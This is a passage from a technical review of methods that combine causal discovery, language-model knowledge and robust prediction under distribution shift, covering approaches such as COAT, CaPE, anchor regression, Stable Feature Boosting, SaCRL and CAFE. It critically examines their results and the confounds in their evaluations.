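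With Gemini 2.0, adding the invented cases to a dataset of 60 real lung cancer cases raised the F1 for links between variables from 0.38 to 0.87. That gain is hard to interpret because the invented cases contain the model's assumptions about the effects of smoking, and FCI treats them as data from real patients.

| | COAT | IRIS | MLLM-CD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting material | Texts or images with a recorded outcome | Variable names | Images and text with a recorded outcome |
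| Source of the arrows | Algorithm | Algorithm, corrected from the literature | Algorithm, with invented cases in the data |
| Graph F1 | 0.89 (pairwise prompting: 0.62) | 0.58 (prompting with documents: 0.50) | Apples 0.57, lung cancer 0.68 (COAT: 0.29 and 0.32) |
| Tests of prediction under shift in the main experiments | None | None | None |

The main experiments score variables and graphs, and COAT's also estimate treatment effects, but none trains a predictor in one environment and tests it in another. Graph scores are a poor substitute for that test because they weight every arrow equally, whereas a stable predictor depends mostly on the arrows around the outcome. Reversing one of those arrows can make a symptom look like a cause. The graphs also have no environment node, so even a perfect graph wouldn't show which mechanisms differ between hospitals.

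### A fallible expert that can be overruled

Li and Russo treat the language model as an expert who is often right but needs checking. Their method builds on an argumentation framework, in which incompatible claims "attack" each other and the program looks for a set of claims that can be accepted together.

The framework is useful even without a language model. Suppose education and race both influence occupation, occupation influences income, and education also influences income directly. The tests correctly find that education and race are independent, but one test wrongly finds that they are also independent given occupation. Occupation is a collider, so both findings could hold only if education and race were unconnected to the other variables, which contradicts other test results. PC accepts both findings. The argumentation method ranks all the findings by strength and drops the weakest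 ones until the rest fit some graph.

The language model is given the variables' names and descriptions but not the data. It lists arrows that the graph should and should not contain. Li and Russo query the model five times and keep only the claims that appear in all five answers. A claim can orient an edge that the data support, but it can't add an edge that the tests have removed.

The table shows F1 on the random CauseNet graphs. The last two columns isolate what the language model adds to the argumentation method.

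| Variables | PC variant | PC variant with the model's claims | Argumentation | Argumentation with the model's claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| 10 | 0.58 | 0.63 | 0.61 | 0.65 |
| 15 | 0.62 | 0.67 | 0.63 | 0.65 |

The model's claims helped a great deal on the smallest graphs and a little on the larger ones. With 15 variables, forcing the claims on PC worked slightly better than argumentation, partly because errors in early tests had removed edges that the model could have oriented correctly. These gains are probably overstated. Another language model wrote the variable descriptions after seeing the true graph. It was instructed not to reveal any arrows, but its wording may contain hints.

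The data also constrain the model's claims less than the design suggests. Once a claim about direction passes the edge check, the program treats it as a fact and resolves any conflict by dropping test results. When the model's claims were poor and the test results were good, adding the claims lowered F1 by 0.12 on average. Li and Russo say a fix would require putting the model's confidence on the same scale as the strength of the tests, which they leave to future work.

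### Choosing which questions to ask

*Causal Preference Elicitation* (Bonilla, Zhao and Steinberg, 2026) gives every expert answer a probability of being wrong. Its method, CaPE, starts with a large sample of candidate graphs, which any discovery method can supply. CaPE asks an expert about one pair of variables at a time, and the expert answers A → B, B → A or no direct link. After each answer, CaPE multiplies each graph's weight by the probability that the expert would give that answer if the graph were true.

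The next question is the one with the highest expected information gain,

gain = H(answer) − E[H(answer | graph)],

where H measures uncertainty. The first term is large when the candidate graphs predict different answers. The second subtracts the uncertainty that comes from the expert's own unreliability.

PC can't distinguish the graphs S → C → W, S ← C ← W and S ← C → W, where S is smoking, C is cancer and W is weight loss. If the three graphs are equally likely, asking an expert about a direct link between smoking and weight loss gains nothing, because none of the graphs has one. Asking an infallible expert about the direction between smoking and cancer gains 0.92 bits of information about which graph is correct. The answer S → C leaves only the first graph, which also settles the direction between cancer and weight loss. If the expert gets the direction right only 80% of the time, the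 gain falls to 0.25 bits, and the answer S → C raises the first graph's probability from one third to two thirds.

Bonilla and colleagues tested CaPE on the protein-signalling data, using only cells without interventions. After 40 questions, the graph had about 14 fewer errors. On 50 genes from the K562 cells in CausalBench, CaPE outperformed the other ways of choosing questions from about 100 questions onwards.

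However, a program rather than human experts answered the questions. It took its answers from the reference graph, with some errors added, and the researchers scored the result against the same graph. Eleven proteins form only 55 pairs, so 40 questions can cover most of them. The experiments are good evidence that CaPE chooses questions well, since the competing strategies received answers from the same source, but they don't show how much real biologists would improve the graph. CaPE performed well when the simulated experts were biased or very noisy, though Bonilla and colleagues note that real experts may also make the same mistakes as each other.

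### The objection that text is not evidence

Zheng and colleagues reject most of these hybrids. They argue that an AI agent may assist with causal discovery but should supply no edges, directions, priors, constraints or causal conclusions. A language model learns to predict patterns in text. If its output enters the search, an arrow in the final graph may come from the dataset, from a common belief, from the wording of the prompt or from an invented mechanism. Nobody can separate these sources afterwards, so the arrow's reliability is unknown.

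An agent can also change the result through small decisions, such as dropping a variable, forbidding an edge because of something in the literature, or adjusting a threshold until an expected hidden variable appears. Even then, the graph still looks like the output of a standard algorithm.

The objection is especially relevant to distribution shift. Suppose many published studies repeat the misleading finding that pneumonia patients with asthma are less likely to die. A language model trained on those studies might support an arrow from asthma to survival, and hospital records would seem to confirm it. The studies and the records have the same bias, so their agreement would be little evidence that the relation is stable.

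Zheng and colleagues built an online platform, causal-learn+, to show the role they have in mind for language models. Its agents summarize the data, explain each algorithm's assumptions, suggest ways to prepare the data, run the chosen algorithm and help interpret the graph. The platform keeps separate records of the agents' suggestions, the user's choices and the algorithm's output. They illustrate the workflow with a personality questionnaire that has 50 questions and nearly 20,000 respondents. If the algorithm draws an arrow between two answers about abstract ideas, the agent should present it as a hypothesis rather than a psychological mechanism. The example doesn't measure whether people reach better conclusions using this workflow.

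The hybrid methods partly address Zheng and colleagues' objection. Li and Russo's framework records which claims it accepted and which it rejected, so a reader can trace an arrow back to the language model. CaPE represents unreliable answers as probabilities instead of accepting them as fact. COAT comes closest to what Zheng and colleagues want because an algorithm draws all the arrows, although the language model still selects what to measure. The objection applies most strongly to MLLM-CD, which mixes the language model's output with the data.

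Another reply is that human experts also learn from text. Nastl and Hardt, for example, relied partly on published research to sort their features into causes and effects. Zheng and colleagues do allow background knowledge into the analysis if a user or expert explicitly approves it. The dispute is partly about who takes responsibility for an assumption and whether readers can see it. Approval is a weak safeguard if the user knows too little about the subject to check the model's suggestions and accepts them all.

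### Agents that run experiments

An agent could avoid the objection by gathering new evidence instead of recalling old claims. *ACED* (Chen, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) tests this ability with a benchmark called ACED-Bench. In its harder part, the output of a simulated system such as a greenhouse or hospital ward has fallen. The agent has about 25 controls to choose from and 15 experiments to find out why and recommend a fix. The names are realistic, but the designers assign the causal roles at random, so the agent can't rely on remembered facts.

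An answer is accepted if the fix recovers at least 90% of the possible improvement and the agent correctly explains the cause. GPT-6 Astra met this standard in 43% of cases, GPT-6.1 Sol in 32% and Claude Opus 5.5 in 17%. Gemini 3.1 Pro and all the open-weight models were below 4%.

The models' main difficulty was deciding what to test. Most open-weight models tested a control that mattered by itself in fewer than half of the cases. The two GPT-6 models tested the right controls in the right direction about 90% of the time, but they often missed the dose or combination that worked. Agents that had tried a working fix recommended it 95% of the time. In the benchmark's easier part, nine of the 17 models correctly answered at least 96% of yes-or-no and probability questions when the question named the comparison to make.

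No model repaired more than 6% of the systems with two independent causes, or of those where a treatment helped one subgroup and harmed another. Limited memory also hurt some models' performance. Agents normally see only their latest result and their own notes, and giving GPT-6 Astra the full history raised its acceptance rate from 41% to 56%.

Simple procedures found working fixes almost as often as GPT-6 Astra, which succeeded in 53% of cases. A script that ranked the controls by their correlation with the outcome and then tested them succeeded in 51%, and a causal discovery algorithm followed by the same tests succeeded in 46%. Neither procedure explained the causes well, and both failed on the systems with two causes or opposite effects in different subgroups.

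## Predictors that combine causal and non-causal information

Algorithms, experts and language models rarely supply a complete and correct list of an outcome's causes, and even a predictor built from a correct list can perform poorly when shifts are mild. Hybrid methods therefore keep non-causal features and use partial causal knowledge to set how much the predictor relies on them.

### Anchor regression

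Rothenhäusler, Meinshausen and colleagues (2018), in *Anchor regression*, add one setting to linear regression that controls how large a shift to guard against. They need an anchor A, a recorded source of differences in the data that no other variable in the system influences, such as a hospital code or a year. Let r = Y − Xᵀb be the error of a predictor with weights b, and let P_A r be the part of r that a linear regression on A can predict. The method chooses b to minimize

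E[(r − P_A r)²] + γ·E[(P_A r)²].

If the anchor is a hospital code, P_A r is each hospital's average error. The first term measures errors within hospitals, and the second measures how much these averages differ. Setting γ to 1 gives ordinary least squares, and setting it to 0 ignores the differences between hospitals. As γ grows, the solution approaches that of instrumental-variables regression, which recovers the causal weights under its usual assumptions.

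In the earlier example, X1 causes Y and Y causes X2. Suppose the average of X2 is 1 higher than usual in one training hospital and 1 lower in the other. A predictor a·X1 + b·X2 then has average errors of −b and b, so the second term is γb². This equals the extra error the predictor would have in a hospital where X2 shifted by √γ. Setting γ to 25 therefore guards against shifts of up to 5, five times as large as those in training.

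| Method | Weights on X1 and X2 | Error when X2 shifts by 1 | By 5 | By 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least squares (γ = 1) | 0.17, 0.83 | 1.7 | 18 | 279 |
| Anchor regression, γ = 25 | 0.72, 0.28 | 5.4 | 7.2 | 36 |
| Anchor regression, γ → ∞ | 1, 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Ridge regression, penalty 25 | 0.17, 0.39 | 6.0 | 9.6 | 66 |

Ridge regression, an ordinary form of regularization, adds 25 times the sum of the squared weights to the training error and uses no causal information. Rothenhäusler and colleagues point out that this penalty is also the best protection against independent measurement errors of up to a given size in every feature. In the example, it provides much of the protection against a shift of 5. Anchor regression does better because the anchor shows that X2 is the feature that shifts, whereas ridge regression shrinks both weights.

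The theory requires linear equations but not a known graph. The anchor may influence Y directly or through a hidden confounder. Then the causal weights can't be determined, but the guarantee still covers larger shifts in the directions that the anchor produced in training. If the data are Gaussian, the method also minimizes a quantile of the error across values of the anchor. This result doesn't require a causal model.

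Anchor regression doesn't protect against shifts in other directions. If the two hospitals differed only in their average X1, least squares would have the same average error in both, and every value of γ would return the least-squares weights. According to Rothenhäusler and colleagues, agreement between anchor regression and least squares implies that the weights have a causal interpretation. This can be true only if the anchor moves enough of the features, because the two methods agree in this example even though both rely mainly on an effect of Y. The developer has to choose γ, since the size of future shifts can't be determined from the training data.

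### Re-fitting unstable features without labels

Anchor regression fixes its weights before it meets the new environment. Eastwood and colleagues (2023), in *Spuriosity Didn't Kill the Classifier*, instead change how a model uses its unstable features once unlabelled data from the new environment arrive. Their method is called Stable Feature Boosting:

1. In training, learn a predictor from stable features, and separately extract features whose relation to the label varies.
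2. In the new environment, use the stable predictor to give every case a provisional label.
3. Fit a predictor of these labels from the unstable features alone.
4. Correct it for the errors in the provisional labels, and combine it with the stable predictor.

The method trains a predictor on the unstable features alone. The stable predictor already matches its own provisional labels perfectly, so a predictor trained on both sets of features could fit those labels just as well without using the unstable ones.

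Colored MNIST shows why the correction matters. The digit gives the right label 75% of the time, and in the test environment the colour matches the label only 10% of the time. The colour therefore matches the provisional label from the digit in 0.1·0.75 + 0.9·0.25, or 30%, of cases. Without the correction, reversed colour seems to be right only 70% of the time, too unreliable to overrule the digit. But if colour matches the true label with probability c, it matches the provisional one with probability 0.75c + 0.25(1 − c). Setting this to 0.30 gives c = 0.1, so reversed colour is right 90% of the time. Using it raises accuracy from 75% to 90% without new labels.

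The calculation needs the stable features to predict the label at least slightly better than chance in the new environment. It also needs the stable features X_S and the unstable features X_U to be independent given the label and the environment. Under that condition, Bayes' rule gives

logit P(Y | X_S, X_U) = logit P(Y | X_S) + logit P(Y | X_U) − logit P(Y),

where logit p is log(p/(1 − p)) and all the probabilities refer to the new environment.

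The independence condition fails if the features are related in some way other than through the label. Suppose the colour depends on the digit, matching it 70% of the time whatever the label. The colour then matches the true label 60% of the time, but the correction gives 90%. The model would follow the colour whenever it disagrees with the digit, and its accuracy would fall from 75% to 60%. We can't detect this mistake from the unlabelled data, because they look exactly like data from an environment where the colour does match the label 90% of the time. In the lung cancer example, the condition would fail if smoking also affected weight directly.

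Eastwood and colleagues prove that the method converges to the best classifier for the new environment as unlabelled data accumulate. The proof assumes that the stable features are already known, but in practice IRM or a similar method has to find them. The experiments cover synthetic and real data, and Reddy and colleagues note that ERM remained competitive on a real medical dataset.

### Learning which invariance to enforce

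As Wang and Veitch showed, the right condition for a stable representation φ(X) depends on the causal graph. Behnam and Wang presented a method called SaCRL in October 2026 that tries to choose among their three conditions during training:

1. It measures how badly φ(X) violates each condition, using a statistic called HSIC. To test whether φ(X) is independent of the environment E, for example, HSIC checks whether cases with similar representations tend to come from the same environment. A function called a kernel defines similarity. With a suitable kernel and unlimited data, HSIC is zero only if the variables are independent.
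2. For the two conditions that hold "given" another variable, it first predicts both quantities from that variable and then applies HSIC to the residuals.
3. It gives condition k, with violation V_k, the weight exp(−βV_k)/Σ_j exp(−βV_j).
4. It trains the representation and the predictor to minimize

max_e R^e − (λ/β)·log Σ_k exp(−βV_k).

The second term is λ times a smooth version of the smallest violation. In the experiments, an average over the worst half of the environments replaces the maximum. β rises from 1 to 50 during training. If the violations are 0.02, 0.10 and 0.12, the weights are nearly equal at first, but by the end the smallest violation has 98% of the weight. A representation that ignored the input would satisfy all three conditions, so the method relies on the prediction error to rule it out.

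The argument for using residuals assumes that they are independent of the variable used to predict them. This assumption is generally false when the outcome is yes or no, because the spread of the residuals depends on the predicted probability. In simulations, the method still identified the true structure in at least 95% of runs with 5,000 cases. With 500 cases, it identified the anti-causal structure in 68% of runs.

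The next table shows accuracy in new environments. The values in the last three rows are averages over the held-out domains. VLCS combines four collections of photographs, and OfficeHome contains images of everyday objects in four styles.

| Dataset | ERM | IRM | SaCRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | 27.2% | 21.3% | 45.2% |
| PACS | 62.2% | 62.2% | 64.3% |
| VLCS | 74.3% | 74.5% | 78.7% |
| OfficeHome | 56.5% | 56.1% | 59.6% |

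The Colored MNIST result is still below the 50% expected from guessing. Behnam and Wang attribute IRM's failure on this dataset to enforcing the wrong condition. But a representation of the digit satisfies all three conditions, so results on this dataset can't show which one is right. CIRCE, another method in the comparison, always enforces the anti-causal condition, which SaCRL selected in 92% of runs. CIRCE's accuracy was 10.3%, so the choice of condition can't explain SaCRL's advantage over it.

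On the photographs, Behnam and Wang kept a pretrained network fixed and trained only a small network on its output. When they trained the whole network on PACS with photographs held out, accuracy was 95.0% for SaCRL, 95.1% for ERM and 95.2% for IRM. They did not report this test for the other styles, where SaCRL's advantage had been larger.

The structures it selected on PACS are also hard to interpret as causal. It chose the anti-causal structure with paintings or sketches held out and the confounded-descendant structure with photographs or cartoons held out, but the relation between a picture and its label presumably doesn't depend on which style is held out. In Behnam and Wang's test, none of the conditions held exactly on any split, and they describe each choice as the closest fit.

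### Do the environments differ enough?

Behnam and Wang suggest checking before training whether the environments differ in P(X), P(X | Y) and P(Y | X), as their proof requires. The developer compares the observed differences with those obtained by randomly shuffling the environment labels. If one distribution doesn't differ, the developer drops the condition that distribution would be used to test. If none differs, the developer uses ERM.

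This check can remove the right condition. In the earlier symptom example, a disease was more common at one hospital than at another, but P(X | Y) was the same at both. The check would drop the anti-causal condition, which is the only one the useful symptom satisfies, and keep two that would penalize using the symptom.

Behnam and Wang also varied how much the environments differed in a simulation where X and Y influence each other, so that none of the three structures is correct. SaCRL's accuracy was 73.9% and ERM's was 61.2% when the environments differed most, compared with 57.2% and 50.2% when they were nearly identical. At both levels, all five runs selected the same incorrect structure, so agreement between runs is poor evidence that a structure is correct. Because SaCRL kept a seven-point advantage when the environments were nearly identical, part of its gain may come from something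 other than learning what is invariant.

In another simulation, the method found the right structure more often as the number of environments increased, from about 72% of runs with two environments to 89% with three and 97% with four.

### When the outcome's own mechanism differs

If hospitals diagnose a disease by different criteria, P(Y | causes) differs between them, and in general no representation of the patient makes the outcome independent of the hospital. Slavutsky and Blei (2026), in *Robust Representation Learning through Explicit Environment Modeling*, therefore model the difference instead of trying to remove it. For a yes-or-no outcome, their model can take the form

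logit P(Y = 1 | x, e) = βᵀf(x) + γ_e, with γ_e drawn from N(0, σ²).

A neural network computes f, which all hospitals share. The intercept γ_e makes a diagnosis more or less likely for every patient in hospital e. Training maximizes the probability of each hospital's labels, averaged over possible values of its intercept:

Σ_e log ∫ [Π_i P(y_i | x_i, γ)]·p(γ) dγ.

For a new hospital, the model averages its prediction over the same distribution of intercepts. If βᵀf(x) is 2, the risk at a typical hospital is 88%. With σ = 2, the average risk across hospitals is 78%, because some hospitals diagnose much less readily. This averaging never moves a risk across 50%, so any gain in accuracy must come from learning a better f.

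The method assumes that new environments come from the same population as the training ones, instead of assuming a causal graph, and it optimizes average rather than worst-case performance. It also assumes that each environment shifts the log-odds by a constant and that the features contain no information about that shift. The last assumption could easily fail, since a hospital that diagnoses more readily may also see different patients.

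In Slavutsky and Blei's simulations, the model's risk was nearly the lowest possible when the environment added a constant to the outcome. When the environment also changed the effect of the cause, the model had a lower risk than ERM, IRM and V-REx. They also tested the model on a version of Colored MNIST in which colour directly influenced the label in some settings. The model came closer than the other methods to the best possible accuracy in every test environment, including those where the effect of colour reversed.

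Their real data include Camelyon17, the lymph-node images from different hospitals, and four laboratory assays that record whether a molecule is active. In the assays, each environment is a group of molecules with a similar core structure. The model was 2.4 to 13.8 points more accurate than the best competing method on each assay. But on two assays its accuracy was 82.8% and 86.6% and didn't vary between runs to three decimal places. A model that gave every molecule the more common label would produce this pattern. If these figures are the shares of the more common label, a constant predicted probability would have given mean squared errors of 0.142 and 0.116, slightly better than the model's 0.149 and 0.120. The comparison doesn't include this baseline.

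### An approximate graph as a guide

Malarkkan, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *CAFE*, use a causal graph to guide automated feature engineering, which builds new columns from existing ones, such as the ratio of two measurements. NOTEARS first estimates a graph, and the method sorts the features into direct causes, indirect causes and all others. Three learning agents then repeatedly choose a group of features, an operation and, if the operation needs one, a second group. Their reward is

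(change in validation score)·(1 + αΨ) + bonus for varied choices − penalty for complexity.

Ψ measures how much the new features depend on likely causes, with weights of 1 for direct causes, 0.6 for indirect causes and 0.2 for the rest. Since α is 0.5, an improvement built entirely from direct causes is multiplied by 1.5, and one built from the remaining features by 1.1. The graph therefore gives likely causes only a mild advantage, and an effect of the outcome can still enter the model if it improves validation performance.

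Malarkkan and colleagues tested CAFE on US census survey data. GRFG is a similar search without causal guidance. The table shows F1 before and after each shift, with the share of F1 retained in brackets.

| Task and shift | Original features | GRFG | CAFE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income, California to Ohio | 0.81 → 0.69 (84.8%) | 0.81 → 0.63 (77.9%) | 0.80 → 0.74 (92.2%) |
| Employment, California to Texas | 0.81 → 0.67 (82.3%) | 0.75 → 0.39 (52.2%) | 0.80 → 0.76 (95.2%) |
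| Income, 2014 to 2018 | 0.69 → 0.60 (86.8%) | 0.76 → 0.37 (49.0%) | 0.79 → 0.72 (91.4%) |

CAFE also had the highest F1 after every shift, which matters because a weak model can retain a high share of a low score. This is the most encouraging result for a hybrid on records of people, although it covers only three shifts and doesn't include a comparison with a model that uses only the estimated causes.

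It is less clear that the graph was causally accurate. NOTEARS can reverse an arrow when a variable's units change, and Malarkkan and colleagues did not standardize every original feature. The method also assumes no hidden confounders. In one test with hidden confounders, CAFE scored 0.64 and GRFG 0.67. When the researchers altered the outcome's equation, CAFE kept its advantage under small and moderate changes but lost it under the largest.

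### Causal structure, or regularization and tuning?

A hybrid can outperform ERM for reasons unrelated to causation. It may shrink unreliable weights, benefit from more hyperparameter tuning, or give more weight to difficult environments. The table lists comparisons that would help separate these explanations.

| Method | Another possible source of the gain | Comparison that would help |
|---|---|---|
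| Anchor regression | Any shrinkage of the weights | Ridge regression with the same training error; shuffled anchor values |
| Stable Feature Boosting | Access to unlabelled data from the new environment | The same procedure with provisional labels from ERM |
| SaCRL | Tuning on the test domain; more weight on difficult environments | The same code with each condition fixed in turn, and with shuffled environment labels |
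| Random intercepts | Cautious predictions near the overall average | A constant prediction; ERM with recalibrated probabilities |
| CAFE | A longer search; simpler features | Random and correlation-based groups, tested in the new state or year |

Tuning is a serious concern when comparing SaCRL with ERM. Behnam and Wang chose SaCRL's penalty weight by accuracy in the test domain, and ERM has no such weight to tune. In DomainBed, choosing settings on the test domain instead of the training domains raised average accuracy by 3.2 points for IRM and 1.9 for ERM. SaCRL beat ERM on the photographs by similar amounts, between 2.1 and 4.4 points. SaCRL as described also trains from at least ten starting points and uses held-out environments to choose among the results, which could help ERM too.

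The CAFE experiments come closest to using the right controls. Malarkkan and colleagues replaced CAFE's causal feature groups with random groups of the same size and kept everything else fixed. Correlation-based groups improved performance by 2% to 6% over random ones, and causal groups by 5% to 12%. So the estimated graph contains useful information beyond the benefit of dividing features into groups. But they reported these gains only for the ordinary benchmarks, not for the shifts between states and years, which test stability.

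They also found that replacing NOTEARS with DAGMA, another discovery algorithm, lowered performance, and took this as evidence that the causal content matters. That inference is weak on real data, because nobody knows which algorithm's graph is closer to the truth. Their simulations are more informative, since CAFE's advantage over random groups was 12.4% with the most accurate graphs and 2.4% with the least accurate.

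Regularization can itself improve results on some tests of robustness. When Malarkkan and colleagues added random noise to the features, CAFE's performance fell by 22% at the highest noise level, compared with 59% for GRFG. Ridge regression also protects against such noise, without using a graph. A more revealing test would reverse the relation between an effect and the outcome while leaving the causes unchanged, and compare CAFE with an equally simple set of features chosen without a graph.

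The most convincing way to test whether a causal condition helps is to compare it with a deliberately wrong one, using the same model and the same tuning. Veitch and colleagues did this with product reviews, and the penalty that matched the causal graph worked better than the one that didn't. General regularization can't easily explain the difference, because both penalties restrict the model. Researchers could test SaCRL the same way on real data by enforcing each of its three conditions in turn, if they had independent evidence about how the data arose.

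If labels from the new environment are available, a hybrid also has to beat a much simpler method, which is to train a network with ERM and then retrain only its last layer. Eastwood and colleagues cite work in which this outperformed more elaborate methods for learning robust features on benchmarks designed to contain spurious correlations.
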